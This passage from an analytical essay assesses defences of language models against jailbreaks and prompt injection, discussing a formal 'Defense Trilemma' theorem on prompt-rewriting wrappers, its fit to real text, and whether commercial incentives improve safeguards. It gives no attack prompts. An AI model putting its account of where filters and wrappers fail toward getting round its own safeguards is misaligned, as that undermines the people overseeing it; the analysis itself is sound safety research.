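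This success supports the view that researchers should have paid more attention to how they posed the problem. The language model inside such a system may be as easy to fool as before, but it can do less damage when fooled. The same approach helps little against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text itself.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development. A company that holds back products for this reason has a strong incentive to improve its safeguards. But the pause also suggests that commercial incentives alone don't ensure that safeguards keep pace. Safeguards can improve and still fall behind, because more capable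 models can do more harm and so need better protection. The pause is only weak evidence about defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, because its stated aim covers safety and security in general.

### The Defense Trilemma

One theorem seems to suggest that some of these defences can never work completely. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before a language model receives it. They give each prompt *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how unsafe the model's response would be, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The score must change continuously as the prompt changes. A wrapper *D* turns *x* into a new prompt *D*(*x*), and ideally it would have three properties:

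- **Continuity:** similar prompts become similar rewritten prompts.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts stay the same, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

According to the theorem, no wrapper can have all three if some prompts are safe, others are unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, so the only question is how well the assumptions fit real systems.

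For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 isn't below the threshold.

In this example, the failure can be tiny. A wrapper that replaces every *x* above 0.5 with 1 − *x* is continuous and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only on the prompt at exactly 0.5, which is no more dangerous than one at 0.4999. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that such a failure is harmless if the threshold is low enough.

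They also prove a stronger result, in which a whole region stays unsafe. It requires the danger score to rise steeply beyond the threshold in some direction, while changing slowly along the paths on which the wrapper moves prompts. In symbols, the condition is

$$G > \ell\,(K+1)$$

where *G* is the steepest rise at the threshold, *K* limits how far apart the wrapper can push two nearby prompts relative to their original distance, and ℓ is the fastest the score changes along the wrapper's own moves. If the wrapper moves prompts in the direction in which the score falls fastest, ℓ is about as large as *G* and the condition fails. The region is therefore guaranteed only for wrappers that move prompts in a poor direction or hardly move them at all.

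### Whether the theorem fits text

Text doesn't naturally satisfy the theorem's assumptions. No prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "car", so the space of real prompts consists of separate points and isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. In this example, a wrapper with all three properties exists because it can replace the unsafe prompt with the safe one.

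The paper offers two ways to apply its work to text. The first fills the gaps between real prompts with imaginary ones, which gives a connected space with a continuous score. The theorem then holds, but the prompt on which the wrapper must fail may be imaginary, so nobody could type it.

The second is a separate theorem for finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is true but hardly a limitation, because ordinary filters are designed to replace every dangerous request with the same harmless one.

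Most real filters make sudden yes-or-no decisions, so they aren't continuous and the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover filters on the model's answers, safety training, human review or changes to the model's design. An experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo placed 82 prompts on a grid, 66 of them unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could make sudden jumps of up to eight grid steps left none unsafe. The test was idealised because the wrapper had access to every prompt's danger score.

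Real defenders struggle mainly because they don't know the scores. In the theorem, even a wrapper that can identify every unsafe prompt must fail, but only because it has to be continuous. In practice, a filter with that ability could block them all. The theorem gives little support to intrinsic hardness because it leaves out the problem of recognising unsafe prompts.

### How clean the comparison is

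The move to language models changed several things besides the rewards for researchers, so it is not a clean test of incentives.

| | Standard image problem | Go | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A wrong label | A win | Often disputed for harmful text, clearer for unauthorised actions |
| What the attacker may do | Change each colour value slightly | Make any legal move | Usually submit any text |
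| Researchers' access to the model | Full | Full for open programs such as KataGo | Often limited for commercial models |
| What the defender may do | Change the model or filter its input | Change the program | Also check answers, monitor users and close accounts |
| Main reward for a good defence | Publication | Publication | Customers and reputation, as well as publication |

Unlimited input and vague goals make defence harder, while extra filters and control over accounts make it easier. Limited access keeps outside researchers from finding flaws, but it also hinders attackers. Defences could therefore do poorly because the problem is harder, even with better incentives, or do well because defenders have more freedom.

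The groups also overlap. Companies employ many of the researchers who study image classifiers and publish some of the same kinds of papers, and academics designed many of the language-model defences that failed on re-testing. Those failures are weak evidence of what commercial incentives can do. The companies' own systems are better evidence, but outsiders can test them only in part.

Go is the cleaner comparison because it changes the problem without making success harder to define or measure, but few people have tried it. For language models, the most we can conclude is that commercial rewards haven't been enough to produce reliable defences in a few years. They seem to have helped with narrow goals, such as blocking a few kinds of dangerous content with few drawbacks.
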